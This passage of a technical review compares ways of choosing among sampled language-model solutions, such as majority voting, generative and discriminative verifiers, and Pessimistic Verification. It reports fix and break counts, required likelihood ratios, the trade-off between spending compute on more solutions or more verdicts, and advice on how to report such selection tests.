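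A selector can also require the verifier to reject the majority answer before overruling it. In the example, if the verifier's errors on the two solutions are independent, this reduces the fixes from 78 to 74 and the breaks from 39 to 8. In practice, one misreading of the problem can cause both errors, so the benefit will be smaller.

If approvals were independent, each one would multiply the odds that a solution is correct, but systematic errors prevent this. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed verdicts by eight language models on solutions by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, one verdict from a randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of correct solutions and 50.7% of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.84. A majority of nine such verdicts accepted 95.5% and 53.4%, a ratio of 1.79. A third of the wrong solutions were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so further calls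 mostly repeated the same mistakes. On GPQA, where the judges shared fewer errors, taking a majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the ratio by about 40%.

### A weak and a strong verifier under the same rule

Agrawal and colleagues calculated the required ratios before they measured any verifier. They then took problems from GSM8K, MATH-500 and JEEBench, a set of questions from India's engineering entrance examination. For each problem they made an altered version, in which the usual solution method either failed or still worked. Mistral-NeMo-12B and Gemma-3-4B were the solvers on all three benchmarks, and Qwen2.5-7B was a solver on GSM8K only. This gave 2,918 combinations of solver and problem.

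The system called the verifier only when the four answers disagreed. The verifier received one solution for each distinct answer, in arbitrary order and without the vote counts. If the prompt had included the counts, the verifier might simply have favoured the popular answer, and the selector would then have counted the same evidence twice.

For each solution, the verifier had to quote the facts it relied on, check the conditions its method required and mark it sound or flawed. The selector returned the sound answer, or the most frequent one if several were sound. If none was sound, it kept the majority answer.

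Agrawal and colleagues ran this procedure twice, once with the solver checking its own solutions and once with gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI with 117 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Verifier | Accepts correct | Accepts wrong | Ratio | Fixes / breaks | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | the solver | 57.0% | 36.5% | 1.6 | 18 / 57 | −3.3 points |
| GSM8K | gpt-oss-120b | 86.7% | 1.8% | 47.5 | 61 / 2 | +5.0 points |
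| MATH-500 | the solver | 56.3% | 43.3% | 1.3 | 28 / 50 | −2.3 points |
| MATH-500 | gpt-oss-120b | 60.8% | 5.2% | 11.8 | 59 / 1 | +5.9 points |
| JEEBench | the solver | 44.6% | 42.5% | 1.1 | 33 / 50 | −2.2 points |
| JEEBench | gpt-oss-120b | 25.0% | 0.5% | 48.9 | 28 / 1 | +3.5 points |

The solver's approval of its own work had a ratio of at most 1.6, too low to justify overturning any 3–1 or 2–1–1 split on the GSM8K figures. Adding its rejection of the majority answer raised the ratio to at most 2.3, which was still too low. The larger verifier improved results on all three benchmarks. Its approvals were as reliable on JEEBench as on GSM8K, but it approved only a quarter of the correct JEEBench solutions, so it had few chances to correct the vote.

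The GSM8K result also held on 813 cases that Agrawal and colleagues had set aside, where accuracy rose from 88.8% to 94.1%. JEEBench is weaker evidence because they had used it to develop an earlier version of the method.

Most of the gains came from narrow majorities. Of the 66 majority answers the system overturned on GSM8K, only 14 were 3–1 splits. These 14 produced ten fixes and both of the breaks, while the other 52 produced 51 fixes and no breaks. On MATH-500 the system overturned five 3–1 splits, and all five were fixes, although the ratio of 11.8 was well below the 27.9 that the stricter condition required there. This fits the lower break-even point, but five cases are weak support. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, all five would be fixes one time in 32.

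The required ratio also depends on the problems. When Agrawal and colleagues recalculated it for each benchmark, overruling a 3–1 majority required a ratio of 51.9 on GSM8K but only 3.6 on JEEBench, where winning three of four votes is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct. A rule tuned on easy problems would therefore leave too many wrong majorities in place on hard ones.

The structured format handicapped the verifier. When Agrawal and colleagues let gpt-oss-120b reason freely about the same solutions and name the correct one, or none, it beat the structured version by 0.6 points on GSM8K, 3.7 on MATH-500 and 9.2 on JEEBench, while using fewer tokens. On JEEBench, free-form judging made 98 fixes and no breaks, against 28 fixes and one break with the structured format. The GSM8K difference rests on only seven cases, but the other two differences are large. Much of the shortfall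 arose because the structured verifier found no solution sound, which happened more often on harder problems. Agrawal and colleagues could not establish why.

The design might have favoured gpt-oss-120b, which had helped to vet the altered problems and so could already solve all of them. On the original problems alone, however, the structured version still gained 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points, and the free-form version gained 4.5, 9.8 and 13.2.

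### Would the stronger model do better alone?

The experiment lacks two comparisons that a developer would want. The first is a majority vote over more solutions for the same total compute. Agrawal and colleagues did not test this, but going from three solutions to four added only 0.6 to 1.4 points, so four more would probably not have matched the verifier's gains. The second is gpt-oss-120b solving the problems directly. It is roughly ten to thirty times the size of the solvers, and if its answers were better than the ones it picked from their solutions, the small solvers would be of little use.

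Ma and Zhang made this second comparison for a related method. A helper model wrote eight new solutions, and the system overruled the first model's 16-solution vote if enough of the eight agreed on a different answer. With DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B as the first model, Qwen3-30B as the helper and at least five of the eight required to agree, accuracy rose by 14.0 points. But a vote over the helper's eight solutions alone, without the first model's 16, scored another 0.4 points higher, a difference within the margin of error. None of the six model pairings clearly beat the stronger model alone.

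The helper in that experiment solved each problem from scratch, while a verifier reads an existing solution and can sometimes judge it with less compute. The result therefore doesn't rule out using a strong verifier with a weak solver, but it does mean that beating the weak solver's vote is not enough to justify the combination.

Ma and Zhang also had models give four verdicts on each of their own leading answers. Under a strict rule, the system overruled the vote only if all four verdicts rejected the majority answer and all four accepted one alternative. This gained just 0.1 points. A strict rule can prevent the system from replacing correct answers with wrong ones, but it doesn't give the verifier any new evidence.

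### Accuracy on contested problems

A verifier can have high average accuracy but perform poorly on the problems where its verdict matters. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones on 90% of problems, but accepts half of each on the other 10%, where the vote is close. If every problem has equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, the verifier is about 9.5 times as likely to accept a correct solution as a wrong one overall. On the close votes this likelihood ratio is 1, so an approval provides no information about whether a solution is correct.

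Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, found an extreme case. One model wrote seven solutions to each problem, and Shu recorded each as a right or wrong vote. A second model, the verifier, then replaced one of the seven votes with its own, also recorded as right or wrong. Replacing one vote can change the majority only if three or four of the original votes are right, so the verifier's vote can help or hurt only on these contested problems.

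In a test on programming problems, the verifier gpt-4.1-mini was right 87% of the time overall, about as often as the solver, Kimi-K2.7-Code. On contested problems it was right 36% of the time, and using its vote lowered accuracy on them by 24.5 points.

Shu's exact formula for the change starts with the share of contested problems on which three solutions are right and the verifier is right too, then subtracts the share on which four solutions are right but the verifier is wrong. The change is this difference multiplied by 4/7, the chance that the replaced vote came from the majority side. It therefore depends only on how often each of these two tallies occurs and how accurate the verifier is on each.

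The programming test had 14 contested cases from nine problems. In three cases, three solutions were right, and the verifier was wrong each time. In the other 11, four solutions were right, and the verifier was wrong in six. The formula gives 4/7 × (0 − 6/14), or −24.5 points. This calculation does not explain why the verifier failed, and with so few cases the size of the loss is very uncertain.

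In larger tests on mathematics, accuracy rose by 24.2 points on 59 contested cases when DeepSeek-V4-Flash verified the weaker gpt-4o-mini, and fell by 11.2 points on 51 when the roles were reversed. But those tests recorded votes only as right or wrong, which treats all wrong answers as the same answer. When Shu counted the actual answers, as an ordinary majority vote does, the loss shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. A weak verifier's wrong answer usually matches none of the others, so it rarely helps a wrong answer win. The strong verifier still raised accuracy by 15.0 points on problems with a lead of two votes or fewer. The evidence that a strong verifier helps an ordinary vote is therefore much firmer than the evidence that a weak one hurts it.

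*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026), a larger study, shows a milder drop. Seven language models judged 3,241 computer programs, and the additional evidence came from running about a fifth of each program's tests. The panel's accuracy was 82.4% overall but 62.1% on programs that split it 4–3. The partial tests' accuracy fell only from 87.6% to 81.7% on those close votes, so the tests could still correct many of them. Replacing a majority-side vote with the test result raised overall accuracy to 85.6%. Following the partial tests alone would have given 87.6%, so the more accurate source did best on its own, as with Ma and Zhang's helper models.

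Differences between problems also distort forecasts. Iyengar used the eight judges' verdicts on GPQA to predict the gain from using nine verdicts per solution instead of one, with 64 solutions per problem. The predicted gain was 10.0 points using acceptance rates averaged over all problems, and 4.6 points using separate rates for each problem. The actual gain was 4.8 points.

### When correct majorities are at risk

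A verifier can do better than chance when the majority is wrong and still lower accuracy, because it can also overrule the many majorities that are correct. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, using disaster-response tasks in which a model plans how to combine software tools, such as flood mapping and damage assessment. Their verifier read the tools' specifications and chose among the three most common plans.

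In 181 cases, the majority plan was wrong but a correct one was among the top three. The verifier picked a correct plan in 90 of them, whereas random choice would have picked one in about 66. But across all the cases it could change, the verifier also overturned 175 correct majorities, which outweighed the 90 fixes.

Chen and colleagues then allowed the verifier to overrule the vote only when the majority's lead was small. This removed most of the harm but left almost no benefit. The system solved four more cases than the plain vote when they chose the best threshold in hindsight, but one fewer when they chose the threshold on other runs. A small gain at a threshold tuned on the test data is therefore poor evidence that the rule will help.

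He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, limited the damage more directly. Three different models debated 1,754 questions and ended split 2–1 on 686 of them. The minority was right in 25.5% of these splits. Having a language model read the debates and pick the winner made accuracy worse. The researchers instead trained a small decision-tree classifier on 22 features of each debate, such as whether the minority kept its position and introduced new arguments.

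The classifier overturned the vote only above a threshold chosen to preserve at least 95% of correct majorities. Of the reversals that changed whether the answer was correct, 81.2% replaced a wrong answer with a correct one. The threshold was tuned for each benchmark to maximise the net gain there, so the gain on new questions may be smaller.

### Why some optimal weights are negative

The negative weights that Kuang and colleagues reported at ICLR 2026 apply to solutions with low scores, which a useful verifier gives to wrong solutions more often than to correct ones. High scores still count in an answer's favour. Shu describes the result as a negative weight on the verifier, which could be misread to mean that the optimal system votes against it. A negative weight on high scores would be more alarming, since it would mean that the verifier gave high scores to wrong solutions more often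 than to correct ones.

Shu proposes another explanation, that the verifier shares mistakes with the solver and a negative weight cancels part of the shared bias. Shu presents this as a hypothesis and tested no process reward models. Kuang and colleagues' derivation assumes that, given the correct answer, the solutions are independent and each score depends only on its own solution. It also assumes that every candidate answer is equally likely at the outset. Shared mistakes could violate the independence assumptions, but nobody has shown how much they contribute to the measured weights.

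There is better evidence that the right weights differ between problems. Kuang and colleagues simulated a verifier whose scores for correct and wrong solutions followed the same two distributions on every question. Weights estimated from those distributions reached 57.1% accuracy, against 54.9% for ordinary weighted voting. With real verifiers, weights estimated the same way usually did worse than simpler formulas with one adjustable number. They also tried and failed to train a model to predict the right weights for each question. A developer is therefore more likely to succeed with one rule for each of a few broad groups of problems than with a separate rule for each problem.

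### Setting the rule on labelled problems

The labelled problems that reveal wrong majorities can also be used to set the override rule, as long as the verifier wasn't trained on them. The developer samples N solutions to each problem and groups the problems by the size of the majority's lead, which can also be measured on new problems. Three groups, such as ties, narrow leads and wide leads, may be enough. For each group, the developer divides the share of problems on which the majority answer is correct by the share on which the main challenger is correct. The verifier may overrule the vote when its likelihood ratio in favour of the challenger exceeds the result.

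The next step is to run the verifier without showing it the vote counts and record how often it accepts correct and wrong solutions in each group. Estimating the rate for wrong solutions takes the most data when the verifier is good. Suppose it accepts 80% of correct solutions and five of 250 wrong ones. The estimated ratio of the two rates is 40, which appears to exceed the 32 required for a 3–1 split. But the 95% confidence interval for the false acceptance rate runs from about 0.65% to 4.6%, so the ratio could be anywhere from 17 to more than 120. The true uncertainty is even larger because false acceptances tend to cluster on the same problems.

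The verifier may then overrule the vote in the groups where even the low end of its estimated ratio exceeds the requirement. Elsewhere the system keeps the majority answer. If the selector uses mean scores, the developer can skip the ratios and count outcomes directly. For example, the developer can take the problems with a narrow lead where the challenger's mean score is at least 0.3 higher, and count how often the challenger is correct and how often the majority is. Overruling improves accuracy on these problems if the challenger is correct more often. This method does not require errors to be independent.

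A stricter threshold doesn't always make the remaining reversals more reliable. When Ma and Zhang required all eight of a stronger helper's solutions to agree, instead of seven, the share of reversals that were fixes fell from 84% to 54%. The unanimous reversals covered only five distinct questions, so the drop may be due to chance, and the sample was also too small to show an improvement.

The final test should use fresh problems and count separately the wrong votes the verifier fixes and the right votes it breaks. Ten fixes and two breaks are weaker evidence than they look, because a split at least that lopsided in either direction would occur about 4% of the time if fixes and breaks were equally likely. The test should also include the plain vote, the mean score without any restriction, and the verifier's own model solving the problems with a similar amount of compute.

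Besides repeating the measurements for a new solver, the developer may have to adjust the verifier's pass mark, which is possible only if the verifier returns a score and not just pass or fail. Iyengar compared two Llama solvers using 19 scoring models. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 accepted the stronger solver's wrong solutions more often than the weaker one's. The number fell to nine after Iyengar reset the marks so that 90% of each solver's correct solutions passed.

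## What the selection experiments found

Shi and Jin ran the most direct test of Pessimistic Verification, using the 30 problems of AIME 2025. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote 256 solutions to each problem, and Heimdall gave 64 verdicts on each solution, for a total of almost half a million verdicts. To estimate what accuracy would be with fewer solutions or verdicts, they drew random subsets 2,048 times and averaged the results. They kept α at 0.1 throughout.

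| | Accuracy | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 54.2% | 16.3 on average |
| Majority vote, large N | about 70% | 21 |
| Pessimistic Verification, N = 256, M = 64 | 83.3% | 25 |
| Coverage, N = 256 | 93.3% | 28 |

Shi and Jin print the best configuration as "M=256, N=64", one of the places where they swap the two letters.

One problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so the 13-point lead over the vote amounts to four problems. Shi and Jin don't count how many of the vote's answers were fixed or broken, but their figures imply both numbers. Pessimistic Verification missed only three of the 28 problems that had a correct solution in the pool. Each of those three had only one correct solution out of 256, so the vote had missed them too. Pessimistic Verification must therefore have kept all 21 of the vote's correct answers and fixed four of its wrong ones.

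Four fixes and no breaks is a good but small result. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, a split this lopsided in either direction would occur one time in eight. The 2,048 repetitions don't reduce this uncertainty, because they reuse the same 30 problems. At N = 256 and M = 64, every draw is the whole pool.

### One correct solution in 256

On seven problems, the most common answer was wrong but at least one solution was correct. On three of them, the correct answer appeared more than once, and Pessimistic Verification chose it each time. On the other four, only one of the 256 solutions had the correct answer, and Pessimistic Verification chose it on one problem and missed it on three.

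The penalty for rare answers had little to do with the three misses. With 64 verdicts on each solution and an α of 0.1, it lowers the score of an answer that occurs once by only about 0.015. It could have decided the outcome only if Heimdall had given the correct answer and a wrong one almost the same score. All three problems involve spatial reasoning, the known weakness of Heimdall's base model.

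The problem it recovered defines a sequence of fractions that starts at 25/11, with each later term given by

$$x_{k+1}=\frac13\left(x_k+\frac1{x_k}-1\right).$$

The problem asks for the remainder when the numerator and denominator of the 2,025th term, in lowest terms, are added and the sum is divided by 1,000. The numbers soon become too long to write out, so a solver has to find a pattern. Heimdall had the easier job of checking a solution. It rederived the solution's rule for numerators and denominators, put in 25 and 11 to get 471/825, and then checked the later steps one at a time. The other 255 solutions could not outvote the result.

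If the solver gets a problem right once in 256 attempts on average, then 37% of the time a fresh pool of 256 attempts will contain no correct solution for the system to select.

### Why grouping by answer helped

Shi and Jin also ran the selection method from *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, which averages the verdicts on each solution and returns the solution with the highest average, without grouping. Pessimistic Verification did better than this method when M was small. The gap narrowed as M grew, then widened again when N was large.

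With few verdicts, the advantage comes from the penalty. At N = 256 and M = 1, the penalty subtracts 0.28 from the score of an answer whose only solution is approved by luck.

With many solutions, the advantage comes from grouping them by answer. Suppose 100 solutions share a wrong answer and each has a 2% chance of being so persuasive that the verifier approves it every time. At least one such solution appears in 87% of pools. Scored alone, it gets a perfect average no matter how many verdicts are collected. In a group of 100, it raises the mean by at most 0.01. Grouping gives no protection against a persuasive wrong solution whose answer no other solution shares.

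Another rule in the comparison used no verifier and instead divided each answer's vote count by the average length of its solutions, because correct solutions tend to be shorter. This beat the plain vote at small N but levelled off at the same 70%, so adjusting for length did not overcome the wrong majorities.

Shi and Jin repeated the test with DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as solvers, using 64 solutions and 16 verdicts on each. Another model first summarised Gemini's solutions, because their frequent backtracking might have confused Heimdall. Accuracy improved with both solvers and reached 93.0% with Gemini, or about 28 problems out of 30. Gemini gained least because it already solved most of the problems. The result shows that Heimdall can help a solver it was not trained on, but with only two problems left to solve, the test can't measure by how much.

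### Sums and means with a smaller verifier

Montgomery and colleagues used the same solver with their small discriminative verifier. They sampled 128 solutions to each AIME problem and 64 to each question in the other two sets. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 1,000 random draws of 32 solutions.

| Method, N = 32 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
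| One solution | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-N | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Summed score | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic Verification, α = 0.5 | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

Choosing with the verifier alone did worse than majority voting on the three mathematics sets, but a rule that combined the two did better than voting. On AIME 2025 the combined rule gained 2.5 points over the vote. Heimdall gained 13, but it used eight times as many solutions and 64 verdicts on each. The combined rule beat the vote with solvers from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, while Best-of-N fell further behind as N grew.

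Pessimistic Verification beat the summed score by 0.3 points on AIME 2025, or a tenth of a problem. Montgomery and colleagues report 95% intervals of about half a point on the two AIME sets, but these cover only the variation between draws from the same pools. The uncertainty from having just 30 problems is many times larger.

The difference is small partly because this version of Pessimistic Verification is far from a plain average. At N = 32, an α of 0.5 subtracts 0.35 from the score of an answer with four solutions and 0.08 from the score of one with twenty. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rarer answer therefore needs a mean score 0.26 higher to win, and an answer with only one solution needs a mean score 0.78 higher. Both rules favour large groups, so the table compares two ways of combining votes with scores. It omits the plain mean, but the tuning that led to an α of 0.5 suggests that the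 mean would have done worse.

When a weak verifier prefers a wrong answer to a correct majority answer, the sum is more likely than Pessimistic Verification to select the majority answer. These cases offset Pessimistic Verification's gains when the majority is wrong and help keep the two methods' averages close.

Summing did much worse in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026). The solver was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that wrote 64 solutions to each problem in five mathematics benchmarks. The plain vote was the worst method on all five. With a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, summing scores within answer groups was less accurate on every benchmark than picking the single highest-scoring solution. Summing also lowered accuracy on the two hardest benchmarks when the scores came from a small probe, which scores a solution from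 the solver's internal activations. On one problem with 16 solutions, the probe ranked the only correct one first, but summing pushed its answer down the ranking because no other solution reached it.

The solver's strength probably explains much of the disagreement. A weak solver's most common answer is wrong more often, so a rule that favors frequent answers does more harm.

Kim and colleagues' verifier reads all the sampled solutions together. The system averages the verifier's scores for each answer on a log-odds scale and returns the answer with the highest average. On problems from the AMC 12, a contest easier than the AIME, it reached 58.7%, compared with 55.2% for the best other method. This result is encouraging for averaging but doesn't isolate its effect, because the verifier also receives each answer's share of the votes and can learn how much weight to give it.

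### Results by whether the correct solutions are a minority

An overall score can hide what happens when the majority answer is wrong. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) reports these cases separately. The solver was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that Korman first trained further on each task. The verifier was a copy of the solver, trained to read a problem and an answer and predict the reasoning that led to that answer. Its score for a solution is the average log-probability it assigns to the solver's reasoning, given the solver's answer. Korman trained the verifier to raise these scores for correct solutions and lower them for wrong ones.

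Korman tested it on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 7 and 10 and a target of 25, one answer is 10 × 3 − 7 + 2. The solver generated 32 solutions to each problem, and the system returned the one with the highest score. This is Best-of-N, so the comparison with the vote does not test averaging. The comparison covers only problems where the 32 solutions included both correct and wrong ones, since no selector can change the result on the rest.

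| Benchmark | Correct solutions are | Problems | Vote | Verifier | Net change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | a minority | 1,387 | 38.8% | 92.9% | +750 |
| Countdown | a majority | 2,096 | 99.1% | 99.5% | +8 |
| GSM8K | a minority | 141 | 19.3% | 38.3% | +27 |
| GSM8K | a majority | 331 | 99.7% | 92.7% | −23 |

On GSM8K, the verifier's overall accuracy was 76.5%, against 75.4% for the vote. It doubled the vote's accuracy where correct solutions were a minority, gaining 27 problems, but lost 23 elsewhere. At these rates, the verifier beats the vote only if correct solutions are a minority on more than about 27% of the problems. The share here was 30%, and a somewhat better solver could lower it enough to make the same verifier less accurate than the vote.

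A correct answer can win with under half the votes, so the consensus is not always wrong when correct solutions are in the minority, although Korman treats this as a sign that it is. The vote still solved 38.8% of the problems in the Countdown minority group this way. The figures imply that, in the minority groups, the verifier corrected at least 88% of the vote's errors on Countdown and between 24% and 47% on GSM8K.

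The striking Countdown result comes from a task that doesn't need a verifier, because a short program can evaluate the expression and check which numbers it uses. Korman also suggests that a Countdown answer shows much more of the solution than a GSM8K answer does, because it is a whole expression rather than a single number. Most mathematics problems are closer to GSM8K in this respect.

Leaving out the problems whose outcome no selector can change also makes gains look larger. On Countdown, the verifier leads by 22 points on the mixed problems but by 15 on the full test set of 5,000. On GSM8K, its lead shrinks from 1.1 points on the mixed problems to 0.4 on all 1,319 test questions.

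### Frontier models and tasks outside mathematics

Few published tests use current frontier models, and it is hard to find any of these that average repeated verdicts over answer groups. The closest is *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), which studies questions about long videos. Qwen3.5-27B answered each multiple-choice question eight times. A verifier then received frames from the video and the eight answers, and picked one answer. The verifiers included two 2026 models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

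| Benchmark | Vote | Muse Spark 1.1 picks | GPT-5.6 Sol picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-Holmes | 59% | 61.9% | 62.0% |
| MLVU-Test | 73% | 74.0% | 70.9% |
| TempCompass | 79% | 87.2% | 88.5% |
| VRBench | 91% | 87.8% | 89.3% |

The differences on MLVU-Test are within the margin of error. On VRBench, where the vote was already right 91% of the time, both verifiers lowered accuracy. On Video-Holmes, coverage was 78.8%, and the best verifier gained about three of the twenty points available. With six options and eight attempts, some of those twenty points come from lucky guesses.

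The verifiers could also pick an option that none of the eight answers had chosen. If such picks count as errors, roughly half of the gain on TempCompass disappears, and GPT-5.6 Sol's lead on Video-Holmes falls from 3.1 points to 1.8, which is no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On TempCompass, Muse Spark 1.1 scored about a point higher when it answered the questions without seeing the candidates, so selection there used extra computation without improving on the better model's own answers.

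The Video-Holmes results give some evidence on the other side. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.0% when it picked from the candidates, compared with 54.1% when it answered alone and 58.9% for the vote. Ma and Zhang did not show a similar gain over both with their helper models. GPT-5.6 Sol's picks stay ahead under the stricter count, though by less.

Phi-3.5-Vision, an older small model and a weak verifier, finished 7.1 points below the majority vote on Video-Holmes. On another benchmark, it chose the first option up to eight percentage points more often than that option was correct, a bias that mathematics tests with free-form answers would not reveal. Qwen3.5-27B, checking its own answers on TempCompass, agreed with the majority 95% of the time, so it had little chance to correct the majority's errors.

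The disaster-response planning tests by Chen and colleagues, in which the verifier replaced a correct majority plan with a wrong one nearly twice as often as it did the reverse, help explain where wrong majorities come from. In each of their eleven sets of sampled plans, a correct plan was present but lost the vote on 18 to 34 of 183 tasks. When they ran Qwen3.5-9B a second time, a correct plan lost both votes on 25 tasks, and the same wrong plan won both times on 24 of them, so more samples from the same source would have produced the same winner.

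Changing the prompt sometimes had a larger effect. On one task, a wrong plan by GPT-4o-mini received 25 of 32 votes under the standard prompt and one or two under a different prompt. Whether the majority is wrong can therefore depend on the prompt as well as on the problem and the solver. In 53% of the verifier's breaks, the plan it chose had more steps than the majority plan, compared with 28% of its fixes. Any verifier that reads whole plans or solutions is worth testing for a preference for longer ones.

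Evidence on science questions is also limited. Besides Montgomery and colleagues' GPQA result, there is a small test by Ma and Zhang on GPQA Diamond, in which a model wrote further solutions after seeing the leading answers. The system overruled the vote only when those solutions unanimously favoured an alternative. All 13 reversals corrected wrong answers, but each question appeared in four separate runs, so the 13 may come from only a few questions.

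### How to report a selection test

An evaluator should count fixes, breaks, and reversals that replace one wrong answer with another. The last count shows how often the selector changes an answer without benefit.

Two rules with similar net gains can differ in how often they spoil correct answers, which matters to users. In one of Ma and Zhang's experiments, a model wrote eight programs for each problem, and the system overruled the vote when enough of their outputs agreed on another answer. Requiring five to agree corrected 2.81 wrong answers and spoiled 0.67 correct ones per 100 cases. Requiring six corrected 2.59 and spoiled none. The net gains in accuracy were 2.15 and 2.59 points.

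The evaluator should then split the problems by whether the solver's most common answer in a large separate pool is correct. The evaluator should also report the number of problems in each group, so that readers can work out how the selector would perform on a harder or easier set, as with the 27% threshold for GSM8K. Problems with no correct solution in the sample form a separate group. Leaving out these problems, or those where every solution is correct, changes the headline gain.

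Accuracy at a single setting of N and M is weak evidence of how well a selection rule works. A rule's lead over the majority vote can grow with N just because the vote gets worse on problems where the most common answer is wrong. The evaluator should therefore report accuracy across a grid of N and M values for the vote, Best-of-N, the summed score, the plain mean and Pessimistic Verification. Including the plain mean shows whether any benefit comes from averaging or from the penalty.

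The number of problems limits what the test can show. A selector that makes no breaks needs at least six fixes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation by the usual 5% standard. Heimdall's test had four, while Agrawal and colleagues' 148 fixes and 4 breaks easily meet the standard. If a selector fixes 4% of problems and breaks 2%, a test with 300 problems would give about 12 fixes and 6 breaks. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in four. With 1,000 problems, the expected split would be 40 to 20, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in seventy. For this reason, Kim and colleagues used 448 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 rather than the 60 from 2024 and 2025, although older problems are more likely to have appeared in a model's training data.

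Repeated runs of the same question are not independent, so Ma and Zhang calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole questions with replacement, keeping all the runs and models for each question together. Their results also show why a second set of problems is useful. When gpt-oss-120b chose among a weaker solver's five leading answers, accuracy rose by 4.9 points on the test questions but fell by 1.1 points on the development questions.

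Errors in matching answers can distort all of these figures. When Kim and colleagues replaced their answer-matching software with a cruder method that was right 89% of the time, the accuracy of the probe's summed score on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, fell from 32.1% to 30.1%. Chen and colleagues had people review 60 cases in which the vote had apparently chosen a wrong plan. In three of them, the winning plan was correct but listed independent steps in a different order. Reading a sample of the supposed fixes and breaks takes little effort and can catch such mistakes before they enter the counts.

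## Dividing the compute, and cases that selection cannot repair

A generative verdict can take as much compute as another solution, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between more solutions and more verdicts. Generating N solutions and M verdicts on each produces N(M + 1) long texts per problem. The Heimdall run that scored 83.3% on AIME 2025 used 256 solutions with 64 verdicts on each, or 16,640 texts per problem. Shi and Jin report 70.0% accuracy with the same solver for 16 times the compute of a single solution. The Heimdall run scored 13 points higher, or four more problems out of 30, with roughly a thousand times as much compute, if compute is counted in texts.

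Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, allow for verdicts that are longer or shorter than solutions. If one model writes both and a verdict is λ times as long as a solution, N solutions with M verdicts each take compute proportional to N(1 + λM). They let their fine-tuned verifiers write twice as many tokens as the solver, so λ was 2. At that length, one solution with 32 verdicts takes as much compute as 65 solutions with none.

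### More solutions or more verdicts

Shi and Jin mapped Heimdall's accuracy over a grid of N and M and found the path that reaches each level of accuracy with the least compute. That path switches between raising N and raising M, but raises N more often. Correct solutions to hard problems are rare, and verdicts can't help select one until the sample contains it.

Singhi and colleagues measured a similar pattern on MATH, with Llama-3.1-8B as the solver and a fine-tuned copy as the verifier. They sampled up to 128 solutions per problem and 128 verdicts per solution. For a compute budget C, the best number of solutions, N, grew as C^0.57, and the best number of verdicts per solution, M, grew as C^0.39. A tenfold budget therefore calls for about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many verdicts on each. They selected single solutions without grouping them by answer. Grouping probably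 shifts the best split further towards solutions, because each new solution also adds verdicts to its answer's average.

These exponents are only a starting point. Iyengar tested several fixed rules for dividing a compute budget, including an adaptation of Singhi and colleagues' exponents, and each lost at least 2.5 points on at least one task. A planner that first measured the models on a small pilot set came within 0.8 points of the best division chosen in hindsight. Iyengar also found that coverage keeps rising with N, while the share of problems solved after verification flattens at a level set by the verifier's precision. Beyond that point, a better verifier helps more than additional solutions.

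### Comparisons at equal compute

Montgomery and colleagues measured how long each part of the work takes for an AIME 2025 problem on a single Nvidia H100 processor. The solver and Heimdall each have 32 billion parameters, and the discriminative verifier has 1.5 billion.

| Work | Arithmetic operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 32 solutions | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1,434 seconds |
| A discriminative score on each | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 seconds |
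| One Heimdall verdict on each | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | not reported |
| Two Heimdall verdicts on each | about 6.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3,424 seconds |

Discriminative scores add 2% to the compute used to generate the solutions, while a single round of Heimdall verdicts more than doubles the total. Heimdall was most efficient in this comparison with two verdicts per solution, but even then it overtook the discriminative system only above about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 22.5 minutes, per problem. By the table's figures, that is enough compute for about 34 solutions with discriminative scores, or eight or nine with two Heimdall verdicts each. With one verdict per solution, Heimdall stayed behind at every N up to 128.

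Montgomery and colleagues' largest lead over Heimdall, 15.3 points at 13.8 minutes, is weak evidence about the quality of the two verifiers. Their timings imply that the system using Heimdall had written only one or two solutions by then, so it had almost nothing to choose from. By 15.7 minutes it had written four, and the lead had fallen to 2.8 points.

Singhi and colleagues compared generative verification with plain majority voting. The verifier matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. But when they also counted the compute used to generate the verdicts, majority voting did better at low compute budgets in every setting they tried.

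| Solver and verifier | Test | Compute needed to match the vote | Larger budget tested | Gain over the vote at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned verifier | MATH | 8 times | 128 times | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned verifier | AIME 2024 | 16 times | 256 times | accuracy nearly doubled |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned verifier | MATH | 64 times | 512 times | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted verifier | MATH | 4 times | 64 times | 1.7% |
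| QwQ-32B, prompted verifier | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times | 2.5% |

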